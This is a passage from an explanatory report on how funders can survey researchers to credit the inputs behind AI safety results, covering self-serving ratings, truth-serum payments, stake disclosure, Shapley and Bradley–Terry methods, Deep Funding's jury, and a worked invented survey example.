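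But a lower claim isn't always more accurate. In one of Caruso and colleagues' experiments, groups of four wrote an essay together. Two members contributed 15 sentences each and the other two contributed five each, so the true average share was 25%. People who rated only themselves claimed 26% on average, while those who considered the others first claimed 21%, which left about 16% of the essay unclaimed. Everyone had seen who wrote what, and few people thought the essay was very good, so there was little overclaiming to correct.

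Thinking about others also had side effects. Among the academic authors who did so, those who claimed more of the work were less keen to start a new project with the same people (a correlation of −0.40). Among authors who considered only themselves, the correlation was −0.09, which could have been due to chance. The essay experiment, in which the researchers controlled who did more, gave a similar result. After thinking about the others, people who had written the most rated their enjoyment at 3.7 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for those who had written the least.

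Thinking about others made the authors happier with the order of names on the paper and didn't make them less interested in collaborating on average, but it did reduce interest among those who had done the most, or thought they had. A funder would be unwise to ask the one maintainer who keeps a library going to list her colleagues' contributions, because she may resent how little they did. Asking her about other *inputs* instead might avoid the resentment, though nobody seems to have tested this.

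It is safer to ask respondents "What else did this result draw on, and what did each thing do?" than "How would the makers of other tools rate theirs?" Caruso, Epley and Bazerman, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups* (2006), warn that considering other people's perspectives can make respondents expect others to be selfish, particularly when they are competing, and then behave more selfishly themselves. The respondent's own tool can come first or last in the ratings that follow, because in a later experiment by Caruso and colleagues, the position of people's own contributions made no significant difference once they had thought about everyone else's.

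### When the answers decide who gets the money

A field experiment in India shows how people rate each other when they know their ratings will direct money. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) tested whether owners of very small businesses could identify which of their neighbours would make the best use of a grant. They put 1,345 entrepreneurs in the city of Amravati, such as tailors, hairdressers and grocers, into groups of about five neighbours. Members ranked everyone in their group, including themselves, on expected returns from a $100 grant and on measures such as income, profits and household assets.

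The researchers then gave grants to a random third of the entrepreneurs. The average grant raised monthly profits by about 9% of its value. For entrepreneurs whom their neighbours had ranked in the top third, the figure was between 24% and 30%, so the rankings helped predict who would gain most from a grant. Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, later reproduced the main findings and found one minor coding error.

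According to a 2020 draft of the study, the researchers told a random half of the groups that the rankings were only for research, and the other half that they would help decide who got a grant. For the average business, $100 was more than a month's profit. With grants at stake, the correlation between the rankings and the true outcomes was 30% to 34% lower. People favoured themselves, their families and their close friends.

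The researchers also paid some entrepreneurs for truthful answers. These payments made people's rankings of others substantially more accurate and reduced favouritism towards family and friends, but did little to improve their rankings of themselves. Answering in front of neighbours made rankings of others more accurate when nothing was at stake, but had no detectable effect when grants were at stake.

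AI safety researchers might behave better than this, or just be subtler. Their situation also differs because they would be judging past help and the grants are much larger. But the self-ranking result suggests that a funder shouldn't rely on payments to make people rate their own tools accurately. Analysing those ratings separately is probably safer.

A funder could run a similar test without deception by randomly choosing whose ratings count towards a renewal decision and telling everyone whether theirs do. In a small field, the test would detect only large distortions. With 50 people in each group and a standard deviation of one point on a five-point scale, the difference between the groups would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 points.

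### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Paying for accuracy is simple when somebody can check the answer, for example by looking at whether the team's code calls a library, but nobody can check whether the library was necessary. In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum* for such questions, and Hussam and colleagues based their payments on a later variant.

Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how other people will answer it. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

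score = ln(share who gave the answer ÷ average predicted share).

Suppose 40% of respondents say that their project needed a certain library, and the average prediction was 25%. A "yes" answer then scores ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. A "no" answer was less common than people predicted and scores about −0.2. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions, so that people have a reason to predict carefully.

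The method relies on people treating their own experience as evidence about others, and doesn't require them to know the true share. In this example, respondents who needed the library might predict that 35% of people will say yes, and those who didn't might predict 20%. Prelec's formula averages the predictions with a geometric mean, which gives 25%. A respondent who needed the library expects "yes" to be more common than the average prediction, because she knows that people without her experience will guess lower. So she expects to score best by saying yes. Someone who didn't need it expects only 20% to say yes and knows that some people will predict more, so he expects to score best by saying no.

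In 2012, John, Loewenstein and Prelec used the method in a survey that asked academic psychologists in the United States whether they had engaged in questionable research practices, such as leaving out studies that hadn't worked. For some respondents, the size of a donation to charity depended on their truth-serum score. These respondents admitted to more of the practices, especially the ones people found hardest to defend.

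People rarely confess to misconduct they haven't committed, so higher figures were presumably closer to the truth, although the researchers had no record of what anyone had done. With ratings of inputs, people with a stake may claim too much, so they should give lower ratings if the method works. But lower ratings could also mean that fear made respondents understate an input's importance. Prelec, who invented the method, also had a stake in the results.

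The main weakness for a survey of AI safety researchers is that a few friends can change which answer earns more money. Suppose that four of 20 respondents honestly say they needed the library, and the average prediction for that share is 25%. "Yes" scores ln(0.20/0.25), or −0.22, and "no" scores 0.06. If four friends of the library's maker agree to falsely say yes, the share rises to 40%. As long as the average prediction stays the same, "yes" then scores 0.47, so lying earns them more money and helps their friend. Among 1,000 respondents with the same honest share, four liars would raise it by only 0.4 points, and "yes" would still score about −0.20, so lying would lose them money.

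Hussam and colleagues used a variant by Witkowski and Parkes that can work with as few as three people. The computer takes a second respondent's prediction, moves it up if the first respondent says yes and down if she says no, and then compares it with a third respondent's answer. The closer the adjusted prediction is to that answer, the more the first respondent earns.

Suppose the second respondent predicts that half the group will say yes, and the adjustment is 20 points. If the third says yes, the first earns 0.91 units for saying yes or 0.51 for saying no. If the third says no, these amounts are reversed. The first respondent also earns something for the accuracy of her own prediction.

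This solves the problem of small samples, but three co-authors can still agree on their answers beforehand. The proof that honest answers earn the most also assumes that all respondents start from the same beliefs and care only about the payment. But a newcomer and the head of a laboratory may have very different ideas of what other researchers use, and a $20 payment won't change the answer of someone whose friend's salary depends on the survey.

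The researchers never showed the entrepreneurs in India the formula, but told them that they could do no better than tell the truth. AI safety researchers might well look the formula up and search for loopholes, since some of them study how machines exploit badly designed rewards. *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) proposes a more transparent method for yes-or-no questions, in which people bet on whether "yes" will be more or less common than previously expected. Friends could presumably still affect the results by coordinating their answers.

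### Rules for interested respondents

An easier approach is to find out who has a stake and take that into account when analysing their answers. The survey should use factual questions to find this out, because "Do you have a conflict of interest?" leaves respondents to judge for themselves whether they have one.

| Stake | Question | What to do with the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Built the input | Have you contributed code, data or text to it? | Report their ratings of it separately |
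| Works for its maker | Has its maker paid you in the past three years? | Report their ratings of it separately |
| Wants the funder's money | Have you applied to this funder, or do you plan to in the next year? | Compare ratings of inputs the funder paid for with ratings of other inputs |
| Friend of its maker | Have you shared an office, written a paper or spent free time with its maker? | Check whether the ranking changes without them |

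These questions should probably come after the ratings, so that they don't remind people of their interests while they rate. Designers can check some replies against lists of code contributors or co-authors. Hussam and colleagues identified friendships by asking group members about one another. This may be more reliable than asking people about their own friends, but in a survey of researchers it would feel like informing on colleagues.

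Anonymity could reduce ratings that are deliberately inflated as a favour to people who would otherwise see them. It is hard to provide in a survey about focal results, because anyone who knows that the answers are about the sycophancy finding knows they came from one of three people. Anonymity also wouldn't correct sincere overestimation. Caruso and colleagues promised anonymity to the academic authors they surveyed, and the shares of credit those authors claimed still added up to more than 100%. If even the surveyor doesn't know who answered, nobody can compare the answers with the team's code.

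A good compromise is for an outside surveyor to know respondents' names and give the funder only totals. This might have helped Open Philanthropy, which could see who had rated it highly. But respondents who benefit from the funder's favourite inputs will still want those inputs to do well. The surveyor's client may also have a stake in the results. EMBL-EBI, for example, commissioned the surveys of what its own databases were worth. A client with a stake should let the surveyor publish the questions and planned analysis in advance, and then the results, whatever they are.

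If respondents declare their stakes, the surveyor can calculate the results twice. In an invented survey of 40 researchers, eight have a stake in a library and two in a dataset.

| Input | Major influence, all answers | Major influence, without people who have a stake in it |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 16 of 40 (40%) | 9 of 32 (28%) |
| Dataset | 14 of 40 (35%) | 12 of 38 (32%) |

The library ranks first when all respondents are counted, but the dataset ranks first when those with a stake are excluded. The library's makers may still have rated it accurately. People often build a tool because their own research needs it, so they may depend on it more than others do, just as OpenAI may have deserved its own employees' high ratings. If excluding these respondents changes the order, the funder should report both rankings and look for other evidence, such as how much of each team's code uses the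 library.

The surveyor excludes respondents' ratings only for inputs in which they have a stake. Someone who built the library can still rate the dataset, unless the library and the dataset compete for the same grant. In a share question, the surveyor can remove the library's row from the builder's answer and rescale the rest to total 100. If the builder gave the library 50 points, the theory paper 30 and the dataset 20, the theory paper's share becomes 60 and the dataset's becomes 40.

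Publishing an input's average rating both with and without the respondents who have a stake in it can reveal an individual's answer. If 20 people give an input an average of 3.00, and the average falls to 2.89 without the one respondent who made it, anyone can work out that the maker gave it a 5. The surveyor should therefore publish both averages only when several people with a stake have answered.

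### Evidence from the makers

A reasonable objection is that these rules give the least weight to the people who know most about an input. A library's maintainers read the bug reports and hear from companies that never publish. They may remember a team that was stuck for a month until a maintainer fixed something. Hussam and colleagues' results partly support this objection, because the entrepreneurs' neighbours had valuable knowledge. After the researchers controlled for many measurable characteristics, entrepreneurs whom neighbours ranked in the top third earned monthly returns 18 to 36 percentage points higher than those ranked in the bottom third.

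But makers can supply this knowledge without scoring their own work. The library's maintainers could tell the surveyor which teams asked for help, when they made important fixes, and what researchers used before the library existed. The surveyor could then ask those teams what they would have done without the library.

Makers will naturally think first of grateful users. The surveyor should therefore ask them for the complete support log and pick teams from it at random, including those that gave up. The log omits people who found the library easy and never wrote in, so the sampled teams don't represent all users. Their accounts are most useful for identifying the kinds of help the library provides, which the surveyor can then ask about in the main survey.

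Some of what makers know is a judgement, such as whether anybody else would have built a similar library. They may have the best information about this, but also the most to gain from saying no. The surveyor can ask them for the names of other people who were building interpretability software at the time. If the makers say that nobody else was working on such a tool, those people can confirm it or point to an abandoned project that would have done the same job.

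## Turning answers into a comparison of inputs

After collecting the answers, an analyst has to turn phrases like "helped a lot" into numbers, combine them across projects, and divide the credit when several inputs contributed to one result. Much of this depends on what the funder values, even where it looks like arithmetic. Two analysts can therefore recommend different grants from the same answers without either making a mistake.

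### Points for answers

Suppose ten teams say that a library slightly helped them, and one team says that a theory paper helped it a lot.

| Points for "slightly helped", "helped" and "helped a lot" | Library | Theory paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 1, 10 and 100 | 10 | 100 |

Open Philanthropy used the first scale in its 2020 survey. An analyst who numbers the answers in order gets the second, perhaps without noticing that this was a choice. Respondents only picked words, so their answers can't show which scale is right. The analyst has to decide how many small improvements are worth one large one.

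Open Philanthropy acknowledged that readers might disagree with its point values. It also gave a possible reason to count only the largest influences: people may overestimate subtle ones, for example by guessing that a literature class made them more empathetic, so small influences would mostly add noise. But a survey of research inputs should still count small influences, because everyday software tends to help many teams a little. A very steep scale would make such software almost certain to score low.

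The analyst can report the ratio between the values of "helped a lot" and "slightly helped" at which the ranking changes. In the example, the theory paper overtakes the library once that ratio exceeds ten. If two inputs swap places only above a ratio of 50, few readers will mind which scale the analyst used, but if they swap at eight, the report should show both orders.

### Weights for results and respondents

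Some results matter more than others. Suppose six modest findings needed the library and two major ones needed the theory paper. Counting all findings equally puts the library ahead six to two. If a major finding counts five times as much as a modest one, the theory paper leads ten to six.

A funder should care how important each result is, but the weights it assigns can easily reproduce what it already believes. If it considers interpretability the most promising area, it will give interpretability results high weights and then find that interpretability tools enabled the most important work. A panel could score the results without being told which inputs they used. Specialists will often recognise a paper and guess its inputs, so the panel should at least finish scoring before the survey's answers arrive.

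Respondents can have weights too. The engineer who ran the experiments probably deserves more weight on questions about software than a senior author who joined for the final draft, whatever their reputations. Open Philanthropy weighted people by the expected value of their careers, which made sense for a survey about careers. In a survey about a focal result, that method would give more influence to a famous author who remembers the work vaguely than to an engineer who remembers it well.

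Unequal weights also make the results less certain. If *w* stands for each respondent's weight, a survey with unequal weights carries roughly as much information as one with

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

equally weighted respondents. With 36 people at a weight of 1 and four at a weight of 20, this is 116² / 1,636, or about eight. The funder has surveyed 40 people but should trust the weighted result about as much as a survey of eight.

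### When a result needed everything

Suppose the sycophancy finding needed the open-weight model, the sparse autoencoders and the colleague's suggestion. Under a necessity question, each then gets 100% of the credit, for a total of 300%. If three funders had each paid for one, each could truthfully say that the finding wouldn't exist without its grant. Anyone who added up the findings in their annual reports would count this one three times.

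The *Shapley value* divides credit for a finding among its inputs so that the shares add up to one. If the inputs become available one at a time in a random order, and each gets credit for whatever its arrival makes possible, an input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Three inputs can arrive in six orders. If the finding needs all three, the last to arrive gets all the credit. Each input is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

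For an input *i* among *n* inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ].

The sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the value of what the team could have achieved with only those inputs. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* arrive before *i*, and the second is the value *i* adds when it arrives.

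The method is more informative when inputs have substitutes. Suppose the finding needed the open-weight model and either of two equally good sets of autoencoders. The Shapley value gives the model two thirds of the credit and each set a sixth, even though neither set was necessary. There are six orders in which the three inputs could be added, and the model completes a working combination in the four where it doesn't come first. In the other two, the set added second completes it.

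To calculate these values, the analyst has to know what the team could have done with every combination of inputs. Five inputs have 32 combinations, including odd ones such as a library with no model to use it on. Researchers who struggle to imagine losing one input can't describe what they would have done in all 32 cases. A surveyor could instead ask for the smallest sets of inputs that would have been enough, and work out the rest from those. Open Philanthropy used a cruder method, splitting shared credit, usually in half, and called such splits subjective.

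Neither the 100% nor the third measures what more funding would achieve. If the funder had another $100,000, spending it on the open-weight model might do nothing for teams like this one, because the model is finished and free to download. Spending it on autoencoders for a newer model might allow four more teams to start projects. Both methods give the model and the autoencoders equal credit because they ignore what an input costs and what researchers are short of now. The necessity figure is more useful for deciding whether to save an input that might disappear, such as a library whose maintainers are about to run out of money.

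### Comparing two inputs at a time

Rather than rate inputs on a scale, respondents can look at two of them and say which mattered more. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns such choices into a weight *w* for each input. It assumes that the probability of people choosing input *i* over input *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = *w*ᵢ / (*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ).

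The analyst finds the weights that make the researchers' actual choices most probable. Suppose 20 of 30 researchers choose a library over a dataset, and 20 of 30 choose the dataset over a theory paper. The best-fitting weights for the library, dataset and theory paper are then in the ratio 4:2:1, or 57%, 29% and 14% of the total.

With these weights, the model predicts that 80% of researchers would choose the library over the theory paper, although nobody has compared them. A survey with a long list of inputs can therefore ask far fewer questions. Having some researchers compare the two directly also tests the model. If they split evenly, no single scale describes their choices, perhaps because they judge the library by the work it saved them and the theory paper by the ideas it gave them.

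The weights measure how consistently respondents prefer one input to another, so they are not amounts of credit. If all respondents agreed that the library mattered slightly more than the dataset, the library's weight would grow towards infinity, because the dataset never wins a comparison. If half thought the library mattered enormously more and half thought the opposite, the two would get equal weights. A funder who divided a budget by these weights would therefore reward inputs for agreement among respondents. To measure how much more one input mattered than another, the survey has to ask respondents that directly.

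### Deep Funding

Deep Funding is an attempt to divide money among the open-source projects behind Ethereum, a blockchain network that also runs programs. Jurors see two code repositories, choose the one that is more valuable to Ethereum, and say how many times more valuable it is.

*Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes how the answers become payments. Each project gets a share of the credit for Ethereum, and the shares add up to 1. An "originality score" sets how much of its share the project keeps for its own work, and the rest goes to the software it depends on. In a made-up example from the organisers' update, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a project with 10% of a $350,000 fund is due $35,000. If its originality score is 80%, it keeps $28,000 and its dependencies share $7,000.

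The originality score would be useful in a survey of research inputs because it measures the team's own contribution to a result separately. Dividing the remaining credit among the inputs then becomes a second, easier question.

Jurors can't compare thousands of dependencies, so the organisers reward people for predicting the jury's scores. They started with a contest for AI models and later added a market in which traders bet on the scores. Several of the contestants' write-ups in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* explain how to turn the jurors' ratios into weights. If a juror says that project *i* is worth *r* times as much as project *j*, then

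log *r* = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ + error,

where *s* is the logarithm of a project's weight. The analyst finds the values of *s* that fit all the answers best. Deep Funding's prediction market uses the Huber loss for this, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. One extreme answer therefore pulls the result less than it would if every error were squared.

A single extreme answer can still shift the result considerably. In the trial run, a juror said that Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, was 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. According to Allan Niemerg in *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Solidity received about 25% of all the funding after this answer was reconciled with the others. The juror had no way to see that this would happen.

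Niemerg, who later took charge of collecting the jury's answers, also found that the jurors' median answer was a ratio of 5, while the median ratio in the best overall fit was 1.8. He concluded that jurors systematically exaggerated differences. Exaggeration is probably part of the explanation, but disagreement between jurors would produce the same pattern. If one juror says that A is worth five times B and another says the reverse, the best fit gives A and B equal value, even if neither juror exaggerated.

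Jurors often disagreed. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025), by a volunteer on the project, examined 611 judgments from 51 jurors. Exactly two jurors had judged each of 60 pairs of Ethereum's direct dependencies, and they chose the same project 63% of the time. With so few pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 74%, and jurors choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. If all the pairs were equally difficult, jurors would need to choose the more popular project about 75% of the time to agree this often, since 0.75² + 0.25² is about 0.63.

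Jurors agreed 89% of the time on 28 pairs of more general software that those projects depend on. The volunteer calls this striking, but some of the comparisons were easy because they were between a critical component and a minor utility. A funder choosing between an interpretability library and a theory paper faces a harder comparison. According to the analysis, longer thinking didn't improve decisions, but it could measure only whether slower jurors gave different answers, because nobody knows which answers were right.

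By 2026, the contest's winning model had divided money among 45 repositories in the trial, and traders had bet more than $10,000 on the jury's scores. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made small losses. This suggests that some people can predict the jury's scores, which is useful if those scores are right. The next round was worth $350,000 for 98 repositories and was run with Gitcoin, a funding platform for open-source work. At the time of the organisers' update, it had attracted about 500 evaluations from 50 people, and the allocations were not yet final.

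The most useful criticisms are in *Deep Funding*, notes by David Gasquez, who competed in both the contest and the market. He found the jurors' answers noisy and inconsistent, and reports that the choice of formula for combining them greatly affected what projects received. In the pilot, one repository of proposals for changing Ethereum got 30% of the weight, which the jurors themselves didn't consider reasonable. He also points out that nobody has defined success, so there is no way to tell whether one set of weights is better than another.

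The organisers have debated whether to stop asking how much more valuable one project is than another. They kept the question partly because asking only which project is more valuable tends to spread money too evenly, which rewards anyone who splits a project into several repositories. A survey of research inputs faces the same trade-off. People are bad at estimating the size of a difference, but without it the weights mostly reflect how much respondents agree on which input was more valuable.

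The market may not remove the jurors' biases either. Yeung and colleagues argue that if traders don't know who the jurors are, they can't anticipate the jury's bias, so prices should approach the projects' true value. But even without knowing who the jurors are, traders can guess that they'll favour famous projects. Traders earn money by predicting the jury's judgments, so they should bet on any bias they can foresee.

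Niemerg's newer tool for jurors, Verdict, shows an AI's preferred project and ratio next to each comparison. For dependencies, it fills in all the weights and lets a project's maintainers correct them. They might change four to seven entries in a list of 70. Maintainers told Niemerg that the AI had usually identified the most important dependencies, and correcting a list is much less work than filling in a blank form. But most of the weights still come from the AI, and jurors who have seen the same suggestion may agree with one another for that reason. Hiding the suggestions from a random half of the jurors would show how much the suggestions influence the answers.

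One contestant found that jurors' weights had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) with how central a repository was in the network of dependencies. Jurors favoured the programs that run Ethereum and gave only moderate weights to the libraries those programs depend on. With 98 repositories, a correlation that small could easily be chance, but there was no sign that the software other projects rely on most gets the most credit.

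Deep Funding's jurors judge a project's value to a whole network, including parts they have never worked on, whereas researchers answering about a focal result at least know the project. Gasquez also asks how the method could cover academic papers and standards that influenced a design. Accounting for such influences is most of the difficulty in comparing inputs to AI safety work.

### A survey from start to finish

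In an invented example, a funder draws 80 recent interpretability results at random and surveys one author of each, and 60 reply. The survey lists five inputs like those behind the sycophancy finding: an open-weight model, a library, a set of sparse autoencoders, a theory paper, and a mentoring scheme through which outside colleagues give advice. For each input, respondents answer yes or no to "Without this, would your result have come at least a month later, or not at all?"

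The list also contains three placebos: a tool, a paper and a mentoring scheme that didn't exist until after the projects ended. Three respondents say yes to the tool, three to the mentoring scheme and 12 to the paper. Perhaps those 12 have since read the paper and now find its ideas so familiar that they think they always had them.

| Input | All answers | Without people who have a stake in it | After placebo correction | 95% bootstrap interval |
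|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 36 of 60 (60%) | 23 of 46 (50%) | 47% | 32% to 63% |
| Sparse autoencoders | 34 of 60 (57%) | 31 of 56 (55%) | 53% | 39% to 67% |
| Theory paper | 33 of 60 (55%) | 30 of 57 (53%) | 41% | 23% to 59% |
| Mentoring scheme | 14 of 60 (23%) | 10 of 55 (18%) | 14% | 2% to 26% |
| Open-weight model | 9 of 60 (15%) | 9 of 60 (15%) | 11% | 0% to 21% |

The library comes first in the raw answers, but 14 respondents have contributed to it or work for its maker, and 13 of them said yes. When answers about each input exclude those from people who contributed to it or work for its maker, the autoencoders come first and the library third.

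The placebo correction then uses the matching placebo to estimate and remove false credit. For the theory paper, it gives (0.53 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 41%. The theory paper falls behind the library because the placebo paper received four times as many false answers as the placebo tool. Using a single placebo for every input would have lowered the shares without changing their order.

The three calculations produced three different orders for the top three inputs. The bootstrap helps show whether any of these orders is meaningful. The analyst draws 60 respondents at random from the original 60, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. She applies the exclusions and the placebo correction to this new group, then repeats the whole process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval.

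To compare two inputs, she should calculate the difference between them in every resample, rather than check whether their separate intervals overlap. Each resample needs to draw whole respondents to preserve any tendency for the same people to say yes to everything. In this example, the answers about different inputs are unrelated.

| Difference | Estimate | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
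| Autoencoders minus library | 6 points | −15 to 26 |
| Autoencoders minus theory paper | 12 points | −10 to 35 |
| Theory paper minus mentoring scheme | 27 points | 5 to 48 |
| Mentoring scheme minus open-weight model | 3 points | −13 to 19 |

Only the gap between the top three inputs and the bottom two persists across resamples. The autoencoders rank first in about six of every ten resamples, which is weak evidence for preferring them to the library. Even if the six-point gap between those two is real, distinguishing it from chance would take nearly 800 respondents, probably far more than a narrow specialty has.

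Even the remaining gap could have been reversed by the 20 people who didn't reply. If all 20 would have credited the mentoring scheme and none the theory paper, the scheme would lead by 34 to 33 in the raw totals out of 80. That is very unlikely, but a bootstrap can't rule it out, because it only resamples people who answered. It also can't correct for advice that respondents forgot, or show whether a one-month delay was the right way to define "necessary".

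### What to publish

Readers need the full questionnaire, including the order of the questions, the definitions, the list of inputs and anything respondents saw next to that list. They also need the rules for grouping open answers. The report should also mention small irregularities. For example, about 20 people who tested an early version of Open Philanthropy's survey named five top factors while everyone else named four, and Open Philanthropy says in a footnote that all five counted.

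The report should state how many people the surveyor invited, how many replied, and how many answers each figure is based on. Accounts of Deep Funding's trial mention 611, about 650 and 700 comparisons, and one public file contains 628. These counts probably cover different dates or sets of projects, but a reader who found only 407 had to ask the organisers where the rest were. Some of the missing comparisons had been held back to judge the contest.

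For each input, the report should give the number of respondents with a stake in it and the result with their answers excluded, unless the group is so small that this would reveal someone's answer. The people running the survey may also have a stake in the results. Deep Funding's organisers disclosed that they had added their own repository to the list of projects eligible for the $350,000. One of the round's organisers also sits on the three-person committee that decides which evaluations count.

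A survey report should show how its scoring choices change the results. At a minimum, it should give results with and without weights, with and without the placebo correction, and under at least one other set of point values. If the surveyor chose the main scoring method before seeing the answers, a dated copy of the plan lets readers confirm this. Releasing the answers with names removed would let readers try other scoring methods, though in a small field a list of inputs may be enough to identify a team.

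Finally, the report should give intervals for the differences between inputs, since funders will use the report to choose between inputs. If the data can't distinguish two inputs, the report shouldn't rank one above the other. Open Philanthropy sorted its strongest influences into two tiers, left each tier unordered, and rounded its published shares so they wouldn't look too precise. In the invented survey, the autoencoders, the library and the theory paper would share the top tier, listed alphabetically.
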